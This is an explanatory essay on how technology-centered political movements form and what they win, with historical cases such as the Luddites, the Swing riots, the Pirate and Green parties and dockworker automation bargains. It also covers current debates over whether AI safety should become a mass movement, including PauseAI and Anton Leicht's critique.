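# How technology-centered political movements form and what they achieve

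## What a technology-centered movement is and how its effects are judged

A technology-centered movement is an organized campaign or party whose main demand concerns how a society uses, restricts or pays for a technology. Examples include the English textile workers who smashed new machines in the 1810s, the people who marched against nuclear power stations in the 1970s, and the Pirate Parties, which have run for office since 2006 on a platform of looser copyright law and less internet surveillance. Like other movements, they use protest, lawsuits, lobbying and elections.

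Technology-centered movements make three kinds of demands. Some want to free a technology from legal limits, as the Pirate Parties do with file-sharing. Others want to stop a technology or keep it out of a particular place, as campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops do. Still others accept that the technology will spread and want compensation for the people it harms, such as payments or retraining for workers replaced by machines. One organization can make more than one of these demands. For example, a trade union may oppose the introduction of a machine and then bargain over severance pay once it is running.

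Sociologists have classified these movements differently. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess, 2005) covers advocacy groups that joined with private firms to promote alternatives such as wind energy, a narrower subject that excludes a technology's opponents. *Social Movements and Energy Democracy* (Hess, 2018) sorts movements to change an industry by four goals: promoting alternative technologies, ending existing ones, changing who owns and governs the industry, and widening access to its products and jobs. Ending a technology is the same as stopping it, and widening access overlaps with compensation because it includes relief for poor customers. Promoting an alternative matches freeing a technology less closely, since solar campaigners generally want the state to help, while the Pirates want it to intervene less.

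Company lobbying falls outside the definition, even when it is entirely about a technology. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, use "movement" only for groups that mobilize ordinary citizens to make up for a lack of power. They exclude business associations, whose members already have power. But firms do join movement coalitions, so outsiders can't always easily tell company lobbying from a movement.

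Campaigns for universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person without a means test or work requirement, are harder to classify. Some want it because they expect machines to take over much paid work, but many supporters want to end poverty, simplify welfare or reward unpaid care. As a rough test, a campaign is technology-centered if its argument fails without the claims about technology. Otherwise it is about poverty or welfare, and a payment it wins is poor evidence of what a movement about technology can achieve, even though the same bill would satisfy both camps.

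### How such movements form

Research on why movements form repeatedly identifies four conditions: a grievance, resources, a political opening, and a frame, which is an account of who or what is to blame for the problem and how to fix it. Few scholars now think any one of these is sufficient. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) states the common view that ideas, organizational resources and political opportunities together influence mobilization.

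A grievance is a harm that people feel or expect, such as a weaver's lost wages or the fear of a reactor accident. Grievances are far more common than movements. In the early 1980s, the campaign for a nuclear freeze, a halt by both superpowers to new weapons, drew a mass following. When activists marched to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023, their own photographs showed perhaps two dozen people. The danger had not gone away, as Meyer's *How to Save the World* counts about 12,000 nuclear weapons in at least nine countries. Something else must account for the difference in turnout.

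Resources such as money, members, staff, expertise and outside allies are part of the answer. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald focused on these in a 1977 article, reprinted in *Social Movements Theory and Post Socialist Movements*, and stressed how much movements depend on outside support. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had prestige and technical knowledge that few protesters could match, and by 1946 they also had an organization to lobby through, the forerunner of today's Federation of American Scientists.

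A political opening is a change that makes officials or parties easier to influence. Meyer finds that openings on nuclear weapons usually come when experts disagree and the losing side turns to the public for help. The failure of the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union was one such opening. Openings can also occur in industries. Hess describes how finance and technology companies invested heavily in American rooftop solar power, which gave its advocates wealthy allies against the electric utilities.

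Framing is especially difficult for movements about technology. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into diagnosis (what is wrong, and who is to blame), prognosis (what to do about it) and motivation (why to act now). People who agree on the problem often disagree about who or what is to blame. In the disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups quarreled over whether to blame moral decline, "runaway technology", the defense industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. The choice mattered because a diagnosis narrows the remedies that seem reasonable. A campaign that blames runaway technology, rather than a company or a minister, has no one to press for change.

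The difficulty is greater with a new technology. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that frames for emerging technologies such as AI are often not yet in place, so people borrow from related technologies or from broad ideas such as fairness and justice. Institutions also have an interest in keeping responsibility unclear. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), they often begin resisting complaints about AI by denying the harm or obscuring who is responsible. The paper advises challengers to map the whole supply chain early.

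Forming a movement and winning with it can require different things. The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 by promising the elderly $200 a month. According to Amenta and colleagues, the group then could not present coherent testimony in Congress, and opponents used the $200 figure to turn the public against its actual bill, which offered much less. Benford and Snow report a related problem among disarmament activists, who felt less able to do anything about the threat because of their own warnings about how severe and urgent it was.

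### Movements and party competition

Whether politicians respond depends heavily on an issue's salience, meaning how much it affects a person's vote, as distinct from which side the person takes. A voter may dislike genetically modified food and still choose a party for its tax policy. A poll that records only the dislike will overstate the pressure on politicians. Zulianello's *Mobilizing young voters?*, a study of the Pirate Parties, comes closer to measuring salience by using a survey question that asked Europeans which issues made them vote. The more people name unemployment, pensions or inflation, the less support there may be for a party focused on the internet.

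The Pirates are a nearly perfect example of a niche party as defined by the political scientist Bonnie Meguid, whose definition Zulianello applies. Niche parties reject the class-based economic agenda in favor of issues that had been outside party competition. Those issues often cut across existing political divisions, and the parties take positions on only a few matters, without a full program for government.

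A niche party hopes for issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles a given issue best. Green parties own the environment as an issue in much of Europe. Ownership determines which party gains when an issue becomes more important to voters, so a new party that makes voters care about pollution may win votes for the Greens rather than for itself.

Established parties can absorb a movement by adopting its issue as their own. This can advance the movement's demand while removing its reason to exist. In the United States, where winner-take-all elections discourage new parties, movements usually attach themselves to a major party, as labor and civil rights groups did with the Democrats and the Christian Right did with the Republicans. Governments can also weaken a movement without granting much of what it wants. Meyer observes that the freeze movement declined when the Reagan administration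 softened its language and returned to arms control, although military spending was rising and new nuclear missiles were going into Europe.

A cleavage is a lasting social division that parties organize around, such as the one between workers and employers, or between Catholics and secular voters. Scholars have asked whether control over knowledge is becoming another, with the Pirates as an early sign of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and entrepreneurs whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry's growth. This bloc is speculative, but a cleavage over AI would need large groups of this kind, with opposed and lasting interests.

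Party sorting is the process by which supporters of rival parties come to hold opposing views on an issue, whether or not their interests differ. Abortion is the standard American example. Democratic and Republican voters held similar views on it in the early 1970s and hold sharply different ones now. Sorting can give a movement a committed ally, but also an equally committed opponent. Amenta and colleagues list issues tied to a country's main cleavages among the hardest for movements to influence, along with military matters and issues where a great deal of money is at stake.

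### Success and its measures

William Gamson devised the best-known measures of success in *The Strategy of Social Protest*, a study of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. The first, acceptance, is whether a group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the interests it claimed to represent. The second, new advantages, is whether the people it represented gained anything during the challenge or soon after. Giugni (1998) explains in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that the two measures combine into four outcomes. A group that achieves both has won a full response, and a group that achieves neither has collapsed. In preemption, the authorities grant the advantages without accepting the group. In co-optation, they accept the group but grant no advantages, as when a ministry gives campaigners seats on an advisory board but leaves the law unchanged.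 When an established party absorbs a movement, the result is often preemption or co-optation.

Gamson also found that groups with a single demand succeeded more often than groups with several, which is encouraging for a movement about one technology. But reanalyses of the same data found that groups did better when they did not aim to displace their opponents, and a campaign to shut down an industry comes close to having that aim. Jack Goldstone, working from the same 53 groups, disputed Gamson's larger argument. He concluded that organization and tactics made no difference, while broad national crises did.

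Later scholars have largely stopped judging movements by "success". A group can miss its stated goal and still win a great deal for its supporters, and democracies recognize most organizations anyway, so acceptance is weak evidence of a movement's effect. Amenta and colleagues prefer to examine what a movement changed at each stage of lawmaking: getting an issue onto the agenda, shaping the bill, passing it and carrying it out. Protest has most of its influence at the agenda stage.

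Gains can also be divided into blocking wins, which stop or delay a law, project or technology, and enacting wins, which put a new program or right into law. Hanspeter Kriesi similarly distinguished preventing new disadvantages from introducing new advantages. Blocking wins are easy to overlook because they produce no visible change.

### The problem of attribution

None of these measures shows whether the movement caused the gain, which depends on what the law would have been without the movement. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Sales fell, particularly in Germany, and Shell gave up the plan. Giugni cautions that even in this case someone else, such as a politician working in private, may have tipped the decision. The answer is clearer for US affirmative action. Asian Americans, Latinos and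 American Indians all benefited from rules that their organizations had done little to obtain, while white ethnic groups that sought the same benefits failed to get them.

Amenta and colleagues reviewed articles covering 54 movements or movement organizations, published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009. The movements' influence was strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, and weak, absent or negative in 16. But the articles disproportionately covered the largest movements: labor, Black civil rights and feminism. Only 3 of 24 analyses of these movements found weak or no influence, compared with 13 of 30 for all others. In nearly all the positive cases, the size of the effect depended on another factor, most often which party held power.

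Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, avoided much of this bias by starting from nearly all protests in the United States between 2017 and 2022. They identified 14 waves and compared opinion, voting intentions and legislation before and after each began. The protests generated substantial online activity but changed little else, with the major exception of those that followed the police killing of George Floyd. Such comparisons can miss slow effects that pass through courts or parties. Still, it is sensible to start by assuming that any single campaign changed little, and to expect evidence from those who credit it with a law.

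Four checks make that burden manageable: whether the timing fits, whether the movement had a plausible way to influence the people who decided, whether other causes explain the change as well or better, and whether the change lasted. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, is a good case for trying out these checks.

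The timing fits, since a large international movement against testing came first. But timing alone can mislead. The civil rights march at Selma and the Voting Rights Act both date from 1965, so the march can seem to explain the law by itself, but decades of organizing and litigation preceded both.

Amenta and colleagues name four places to look for how a movement influenced policy: the plans and agendas of political leaders, the content of proposals, the votes of key legislators, and the speed or manner of implementation. The president mainly controls nuclear policy, so evidence of influence on the treaty has to come from the first two. Leaders' own accounts will seldom provide it because officials prefer to take the credit themselves, so Meyer looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests.

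Other possible causes make the treaty weaker evidence of the movement's influence. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both superpowers a strong reason of their own to reduce the danger, so the movement can claim at most part of the credit. Researchers can estimate a campaign's share more closely by comparing states or countries where it was strong with similar ones where it was weak, but a single treaty allows no such comparison.

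Durability means both that a law survives and that its effect lasts. The treaty is still in force, and the three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, but they moved the tests underground and carried out more of them.

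## Four views of what such movements can do

Scholars and campaigners hold four main views of what a technology-centered movement can achieve. Optimists think a technology can divide voters for as long as class or religion has. Skeptics expect established parties to take over the issue, or voters to turn to more pressing worries. The other two views come from within AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Activists argue that governments will act only under mass pressure, while their critics argue that such pressure will lead to the wrong policies.

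### Lasting division

The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent. Factories created a large class of wage workers whose interests differed from their employers' and stayed the same for generations. This let labor parties organize around that division for most of the twentieth century, even though few of their voters were campaigning about machinery.

*Sailing Along New Cleavages* (2013) makes a case of this kind for information rights. It examines the Swedish Pirate Party, which won 7.1 percent of the Swedish vote in the 2009 European Parliament election, three years after its founding. The study finds that populism, a common explanation for the sudden success of new parties, fits the Pirates poorly. They were anti-authoritarian and transnational in outlook, and wanted civil liberties for young people, open access to culture and respect for personal integrity online. If those values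 belong to a generation that grew up with the internet, the vote was an early sign of a division that older parties did not represent.

Green parties offer better evidence because they have lasted. *Fertile soil* (Grant and Tilley, 2018) calls them the most enduring and cohesive new party family since the Social Democrats, and notes that many grew directly out of demonstrations against nuclear power. It compares 347 national elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015. Greens did better in richer countries and in those with a tangible environmental dispute, measured by nuclear power production. A technology that people can see does seem to help a party survive. But a party can last for decades and stay small. Greens averaged only 3.8 percent of the vote where they stood for election.

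For AI, the case is that it could affect the pay, schooling and news of nearly everyone, election after election, whereas copyright law mattered intensely to only a minority of internet users. People who live off the industry would form one camp, the "AI-loyalist" bloc, and workers who had lost income to it could form another. A reader commenting on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay about political polarization, instead expects a split between nationalists and internationalists. Anyone making such a forecast has to decide where to place people with mixed interests, such as a programmer who uses AI all day and fears losing work to it.

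### Absorption

Standard models of elections place parties along a line, such as left to right, and assume that each competes with its neighbors by moving closer to them or further away. Meguid (2005) argues in *Competition Between Unequals* that large parties can also compete with a niche party by changing an issue's salience or its ownership. A large party can therefore help or hurt a niche party even when their positions are far apart.

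A large party can respond to a niche party in three ways. It can ignore the niche party's issue, which suggests to voters that the issue is unimportant and should lower the niche party's vote. It can adopt the niche party's position, which Meguid calls accommodation. Voters who mainly want results can then get a similar policy from a party with a real chance of governing, so the niche party should lose them. Or it can oppose the position, which draws attention to the issue and makes the niche party look like the only choice for voters who disagree with the large party, so the niche party's vote should rise.

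A large party may want that rise if the votes come from its main competitor. *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a University of Rochester summary of Meguid's later book, describes how a Republican group paid for television advertisements in the 2000 US presidential election praising the environmental record of the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, most of whose voters came from the Democrats. The summary says the tactic tipped the election, but this is hard to establish because Florida decided the result by 537 votes, and many things could have shifted that many. The more familiar response is for large parties to adopt the small party's issue. After the British Greens won 14.9 percent in the 1989 European election, both large parties tried to look greener, and Labour eventually took over the issue as the Greens declined.

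Meguid tested the theory on green and radical-right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. According to Grant and Tilley, opposition from both the center-left and the center-right was associated with a six-point gain for the niche party, while dismissal and adoption were associated with substantial losses. The two large parties never jointly opposed a Green party in that period, so the six-point figure is limited evidence about Greens.

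Later work suggests that adoption is less harmful than it had seemed. Grant and Tilley found that it hurt young Green parties but helped those that had already survived several elections. A University of Oxford blog post on their article attributes the difference to reputation, since a new party has not yet persuaded voters that the issue is its own, while an older one gains when its rivals make the issue more prominent. *How established parties reduce other parties’ electoral support* reports that, in 296 election results for 28 Western European parties, copying a party's position reduced its support only if the largest established competitor also ruled out all cooperation with it.

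Williams and Hunger (2022), in *How challenger party issue entrepreneurship and mainstream party strategies drive public issue salience*, looked at individual voters. Where mainstream parties stood closer to the radical right on immigration, more people named immigration as a top national problem, but voters did not like the radical-right party any better. The mainstream parties may have been following public concern as well as causing it. Either way, when mainstream parties adopt a movement's position, its issue can gain attention without the movement becoming more popular. That is bad for a party but possibly good for a campaign that only wants a law.

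An issue can also lose out to other concerns. Earlier studies that Grant and Tilley review found that Americans grew more skeptical of climate change in states where unemployment rose, and that voters who thought the economy was weak punished governments more severely for environmental policies. AI may be an exception, because a recession that people blamed on AI would make the issue more prominent. But those people might then demand jobs and benefits, which voters already associate with established parties.

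### Mass pressure

PauseAI, an international group that wants a treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI, thinks politicians already hear good arguments but lack a reason to act on them. At the group's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. A legislator who acts first risks a fight with a growing industry and may look foolish. PauseAI argues that a visible group of concerned voters lowers these risks. Voters' letters don't have to be eloquent, because experts can make the technical case. The letters show politicians how many people will remember the issue at the next election.

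PauseAI also argues that a movement has to exist before a crisis, because public attention rises and fades too quickly for anyone to build one in time. The group is still far from having the constituency it describes. Its largest protest, in London, drew about 300 people.

*AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report from Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, reaches similar conclusions. It describes a civil-society response that is small, based mostly in richer countries, and divided between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction. It calls most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a November 2025 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, lists what insiders had won: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security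 Institute, and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Activists conclude that such rules need a constituency to defend them.

Cathy Rogers, a Social Change Lab researcher, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together despite very different tactics because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, neighbors fighting a data center and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such shared goal. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Lab makes the same point about local victories, but one of its examples mistakenly credits San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to outrage over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit. San Francisco passed the ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams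 in January 2020.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which overcame a deeply rooted economic interest. It combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support, as PauseAI hopes to do. But the campaign took 20 years to win the 1807 ban on the trade, and slavery itself lasted for decades more, which is too slow for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

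Mass movements also attract militants, whose influence on the movement's moderates is called the radical flank effect. Militants can make an issue more prominent and make moderates seem reasonable to deal with, or they can discredit everyone associated with the cause. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021, with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group declared that it had failed, but Transformer reports that moderate organizations then gained ground and policy changed. However, energy prices were soaring in the same period and would have made insulation a bigger issue even without the roadblocks.

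### Misdirection

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement for AI safety would harm that cause. He says the case that people could lose control of AI is complicated and has not caught on as a political platform. Organizers would therefore have to keep their message very simple and recruit people with other worries, such as jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies.

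Such a movement would struggle to settle on a demand because the policies that would make AI safer depend on details that keep changing, including how companies train their models and how competitive Chinese models are. Leicht thinks a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been stuck by 2025 with an unworkable demand. A small group of experts can drop a policy quickly, but committed members of a movement can feel betrayed when its goal changes. Leicht draws a comparison with Brexit, where the Leave campaign united people with very different grievances around one policy, but no one could easily transfer that coalition to another issue. The AI measures that campaigners were pursuing, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, were too modest to rally a crowd.

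Members also would not know whether they were winning, because no one can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, and can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Some apparent victories could even be harmful, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

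Leicht expects that without a stable demand or a measure of progress, the movement will drift toward the grievances that brought people in, particularly in a populist 2028 election. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that respond to a general wish for regulation but do little about catastrophic risk. Outsiders may also recast the cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which favors a broader base, describes a March 2026 rally against the AI race outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. AI-generated coverage of the rally showed a crowd around a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS".

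Organizing could also discredit support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 US senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht attributes this partly to opposition from the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn and others, which senators believed was genuine. Had AI safety funders spent months cultivating that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, or organized support presented as spontaneous. In Leicht's view, legislators care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but treat them as a sign of a much wider mood, and they stop doing so once they learn that someone assembled the group.

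The last harm is to experts. Leicht accepts that militants can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate. In AI safety, the two groups may share funders and a name, and most people know too little about the field to tell them apart. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a purported threat from an activist said to belong to the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI bars its members from illegal activity, but both had to answer for one person's alleged conduct.

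Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency on its own issue. Leicht points to Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by working on legislation against AI-generated sexual images of children. Workers could do the same on employment, and artists on copyright. A narrow group is less able to drift from its original aim, and its mistakes do not discredit AI safety as a whole.

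John Sherman, a movement builder who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk, replied to Leicht that politicians will do nothing without the public, that people trust their neighbors more than experts, and that a small circle in San Francisco has no right to decide who discusses a danger to everyone's children. Leicht answered that anyone may engage, and objected only to building such engagement strategically. That distinction can be hard to apply, because a campaign that starts among neighbors may later take outside money and hire organizers.

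Another reader challenged the Brexit comparison, pointing out that much of the Leave coalition later regrouped under the same leader, who told supporters that elites had thwarted Brexit. Shifting goals may therefore be a strength in a populist movement. But the reader added that this rarely produces good policy, which concedes Leicht's larger point.

PauseAI responds by keeping one demand, a pause, which it treats as a means and would abandon for a better one. A charter binds local chapters, and the central organization can withdraw their right to use the name. This arrangement may prevent drift, but someone still has to define which systems a pause covers, and that definition will change as often as Leicht says. Activists can fairly respond that modest proposals have not fared well either. California's SB 1047, a fairly light safety bill that experts supported, met heavy opposition from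 industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Where the views disagree

The four views lead to different predictions on five questions. Meguid's theory predates the debate over AI, so the absorption column extends its reasoning.

| Question | Lasting division | Absorption | Mass pressure | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the people harmed blame the technology? | Yes, and they form a lasting bloc | Some do, but many blame the economy or the government | Yes, once organizers make the connection | Yes, but over jobs or inequality more than catastrophic risk |
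| Does a separate party help? | Yes, it gives the division a permanent voice | Mainly as a threat that makes large parties adopt the issue | It is unnecessary if voters press every party | No, narrow interest groups do better |
| Is blocking easier than enacting? | At first, until the party shares power | No, large parties readily enact mild versions | Yes, but enough pressure can achieve both | Yes, anger can kill a bill but cannot design a good one |
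| Is concern about AI strong enough to move votes, and does it stay cross-party? | Strong, with new camps that cut across the old parties | Weak or brief, and cross-party only while large parties agree | Strong if organized, and cross-party with discipline | Strong on jobs, weak on safety, and likely to become partisan |
| Does concern become law against industry money? | Yes, once a party depends on those voters | Yes, in diluted form | Yes, if politicians can see the voters | Sometimes, but seldom as law that reduces the main risks |

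PauseAI wants to block a technology, but a pause would require governments to negotiate, pass and enforce a treaty. A record of movements blocking individual projects would therefore give PauseAI only modest encouragement.

A separate party's prospects depend partly on the country. Grant and Tilley found that Green parties did better where regional governments had real power, probably because small parties can win regional elections first and build a reputation. The electoral system made little difference to their share of the vote, although it strongly affects how many seats a given share wins.

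Nearly everyone in the AI safety debate wants to keep the issue from becoming partisan, and many cite climate change as a warning. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that the climate movement became partisan despite its universal message. Its remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed to the left, and they threatened particular industries, which spent heavily to make the cause look left-wing. The essay advises safety groups to stay silent on unrelated issues and to recruit champions in both parties. One commenter replied that the left is the natural ally and that avoiding it has been a mistake, because safety-minded people joined AI companies instead of opposing them.

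If the essay is right about climate, an industry can defeat a movement by spending money to tie its issue to one party, without changing anyone's mind about the technology. The AI industry has enough money to try this. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs are US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

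## What movements against automation have won

Workers attacked machines long before they had parties or legal trade unions. In 1675, weavers in Spitalfields, London, spent four days breaking and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. The most famous machine-breakers, the Luddites, were English textile workers active mainly between 1811 and 1816 who claimed to follow a fictional leader, Ned or General Ludd.

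Most Luddites used machines every day, though "Luddite" now means a person who dislikes new technology. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as mainly skilled workers who objected to employers using machines to cut wages and turn out inferior goods. In Nottinghamshire, knitters had worked on stocking frames for generations. They opposed using wide frames to make cheap material that employers cut up and sewed into stockings, and hiring people who had not completed a seven-year apprenticeship. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, objected more directly to the technology, because the new shearing frame did the same job with less skill.

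Textile workers had first appealed to Parliament. A bill to regulate the knitters' wages and apprenticeships failed in the 1770s, and in 1809 Parliament repealed the ban on unapprenticed labor in the woolen trade. Workers then submitted mass petitions, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures, but according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they won no meaningful support from the government.

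### Bargaining by breaking frames

In the first Luddite action, in February and early March 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled knitting frames without destroying them by removing their jack-wires. They left the wires in local churches as "hostages" until employers paid fair prices and stopped hiring unapprenticed workers. When employers refused, the knitters reportedly smashed 60 frames in one night. That November, a crowd attacking a hosier's house at Bulwell broke in after a defender shot one of them dead. They destroyed every wide frame but left the standard ones.

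The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot" and explained why a strike would often have been less effective. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so an employer could usually find someone willing to keep working. Most firms owned the frames and rented them to the knitters, which gave the firms great control over their workers but left the frames exposed to attack in hundreds of villages. A broken frame stopped production even if some knitters did not support the dispute.

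Frame-breaking won concessions, but the knitters could not make them last. After the first attacks, a public meeting in Nottingham resolved to restore earlier piece rates, which calmed the area for a while. Later agreements collapsed because some employers ignored them and no union had the legal standing to enforce them. Each collapse set off more frame-breaking.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight in Portugal and Spain in 1808. The Frame-Breaking Act, which became law on March 20, 1812, raised the maximum penalty for destroying a frame from fourteen years in a penal colony to death. Because it passed so late in the month, the attacks that continued into March are weak evidence for Griffin's view that it was ineffectual. Judges do not seem to have sentenced anyone to death under the act, because they preferred to use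 older laws.

Binfield attributes the end of the Luddite movement to troops and spies, some concessions on wages and machinery, cheaper food, and the repeal of wartime trade restrictions that had closed export markets. The last two had little to do with machines, so it is hard to say how much the frame-breaking itself achieved, but it did not stop the factory system from spreading.

Some earlier campaigns had achieved more. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use there until the late 1780s, and attacks in Wiltshire in 1802 delayed cloth-finishing machines for several years. In 1727, after weavers had wrecked looms and houses across the west of England, Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. Hobsbawm concludes that riot was at least as effective as any other form of union pressure available at the time, but adds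 that this "is not to claim much".

### The Swing riots

The Swing riots of 1830 had a more lasting effect on machinery. Farm laborers in southern and eastern England earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain from the husk, with hand tools. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, laborers smashed these machines, burned haystacks and barns, and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". They also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief.

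Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines helped cause the unrest. They located the machines through newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in those with at least one. Some other factor might explain this difference, and farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble.

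Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to isolate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay were less likely to have machines, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil explains, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots in 1830–32.

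That estimate of riots per machine looks too large, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Gaps in the records probably explain much of the excess. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of these. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be somewhat less than one riot per machine. The method also assumes that soil affected unrest only through threshing machines. Wheat districts may have differed in other ways, but soil did not predict unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption.

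The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where laborers had kept animals. Both comparisons are simple correlations, but they suggest that people fought hardest against machines when they had no other way to earn a living.

After the Swing riots, threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the early 1840s, partly because farmers who repaired or replaced them risked arson. Griffin calls this arguably the riots' greatest success. Farmers also granted wage increases but soon took most of them back. Courts across the country sent 505 people to the penal colony in what is now Tasmania, and 19 were executed.

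The laborers blocked the machines without winning a law or a contract, but they had help. Some farmers left their machines out for the crowds to destroy, and magistrates often advised farmers to stop using them, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded the magistrates. Hobsbawm says that no one can determine how much of the result was due to the laborers and how much to employers who had never wanted the machines. Comparing districts could help answer that question. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper that preceded Caprettini and Voth's 2020 article, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. This finding is not in the main text of the 2020 article, so it deserves less weight than their results on the causes of unrest.

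### Did the riots win political reform?

The Swing riots may also have helped change the political system. The Reform Act of 1832 gave parliamentary seats to growing industrial cities and extended the vote to more property holders. The Whigs supported it and most Tories opposed it, so the general election of spring 1831 was in effect a referendum on reform. Most of the riots took place between that election and the previous one, which was held in the summer of 1830.

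In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. After accounting for earlier Whig support and local conditions, they found that each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. They argue that frightened voters and landowners chose limited reform to prevent revolution. Riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect. Local riots also did not predict the 1830 result, which supports their finding because most of the riots happened after that election.

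The average Whig share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. The study attributes about half of this increase to the riots, but by its calculation they would have raised the share to 48.1 percent, which is closer to two-fifths of the increase. A second method, based on each constituency's distance from the village where the riots began, produced estimates two to five times as large.

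Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalyzed the study and argues that the two methods gave different results because the study did not allow for effects that were nonlinear and varied between places. Saiegh rejects both the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill and the claim that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. Aidt and Franck's later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, also gives the rural riots a smaller role. It concerns the House of Commons vote of March 1831, before the election, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. The paper finds that violent unrest in towns influenced members' votes but rural unrest did not, and that petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than either.

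Even if the riots helped to pass the Reform Act, the act mainly benefited people other than the rioters. It did not restrict threshing machines, compensate the workers they replaced, or give farm laborers the vote. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher, although more generous relief had been one of the rioters' demands.

### Contracts

Later unions could stop production legally, and employers could trust them to keep a bargain. The best-known American bargain of this kind is the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, reached with shipping employers in October 1960. For decades the union had protected jobs through work rules that set minimum crew sizes, limited the weight of each load and required workers to handle some cargo twice. Its president, Harry Bridges, concluded that the union could not keep machinery out forever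 and should sell its consent while employers would still pay for it.

Employers gained the right to bring in machines and drop many of the old rules. In return, they paid $29 million over about five and a half years into a fund for the workers. Fully registered longshoremen were promised no layoffs and a minimum weekly pay if machines reduced the available work. Those with 25 years of service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or retire a few years earlier and receive monthly payments. The less senior "B" men did not get these guarantees, so they bore more of the risk.

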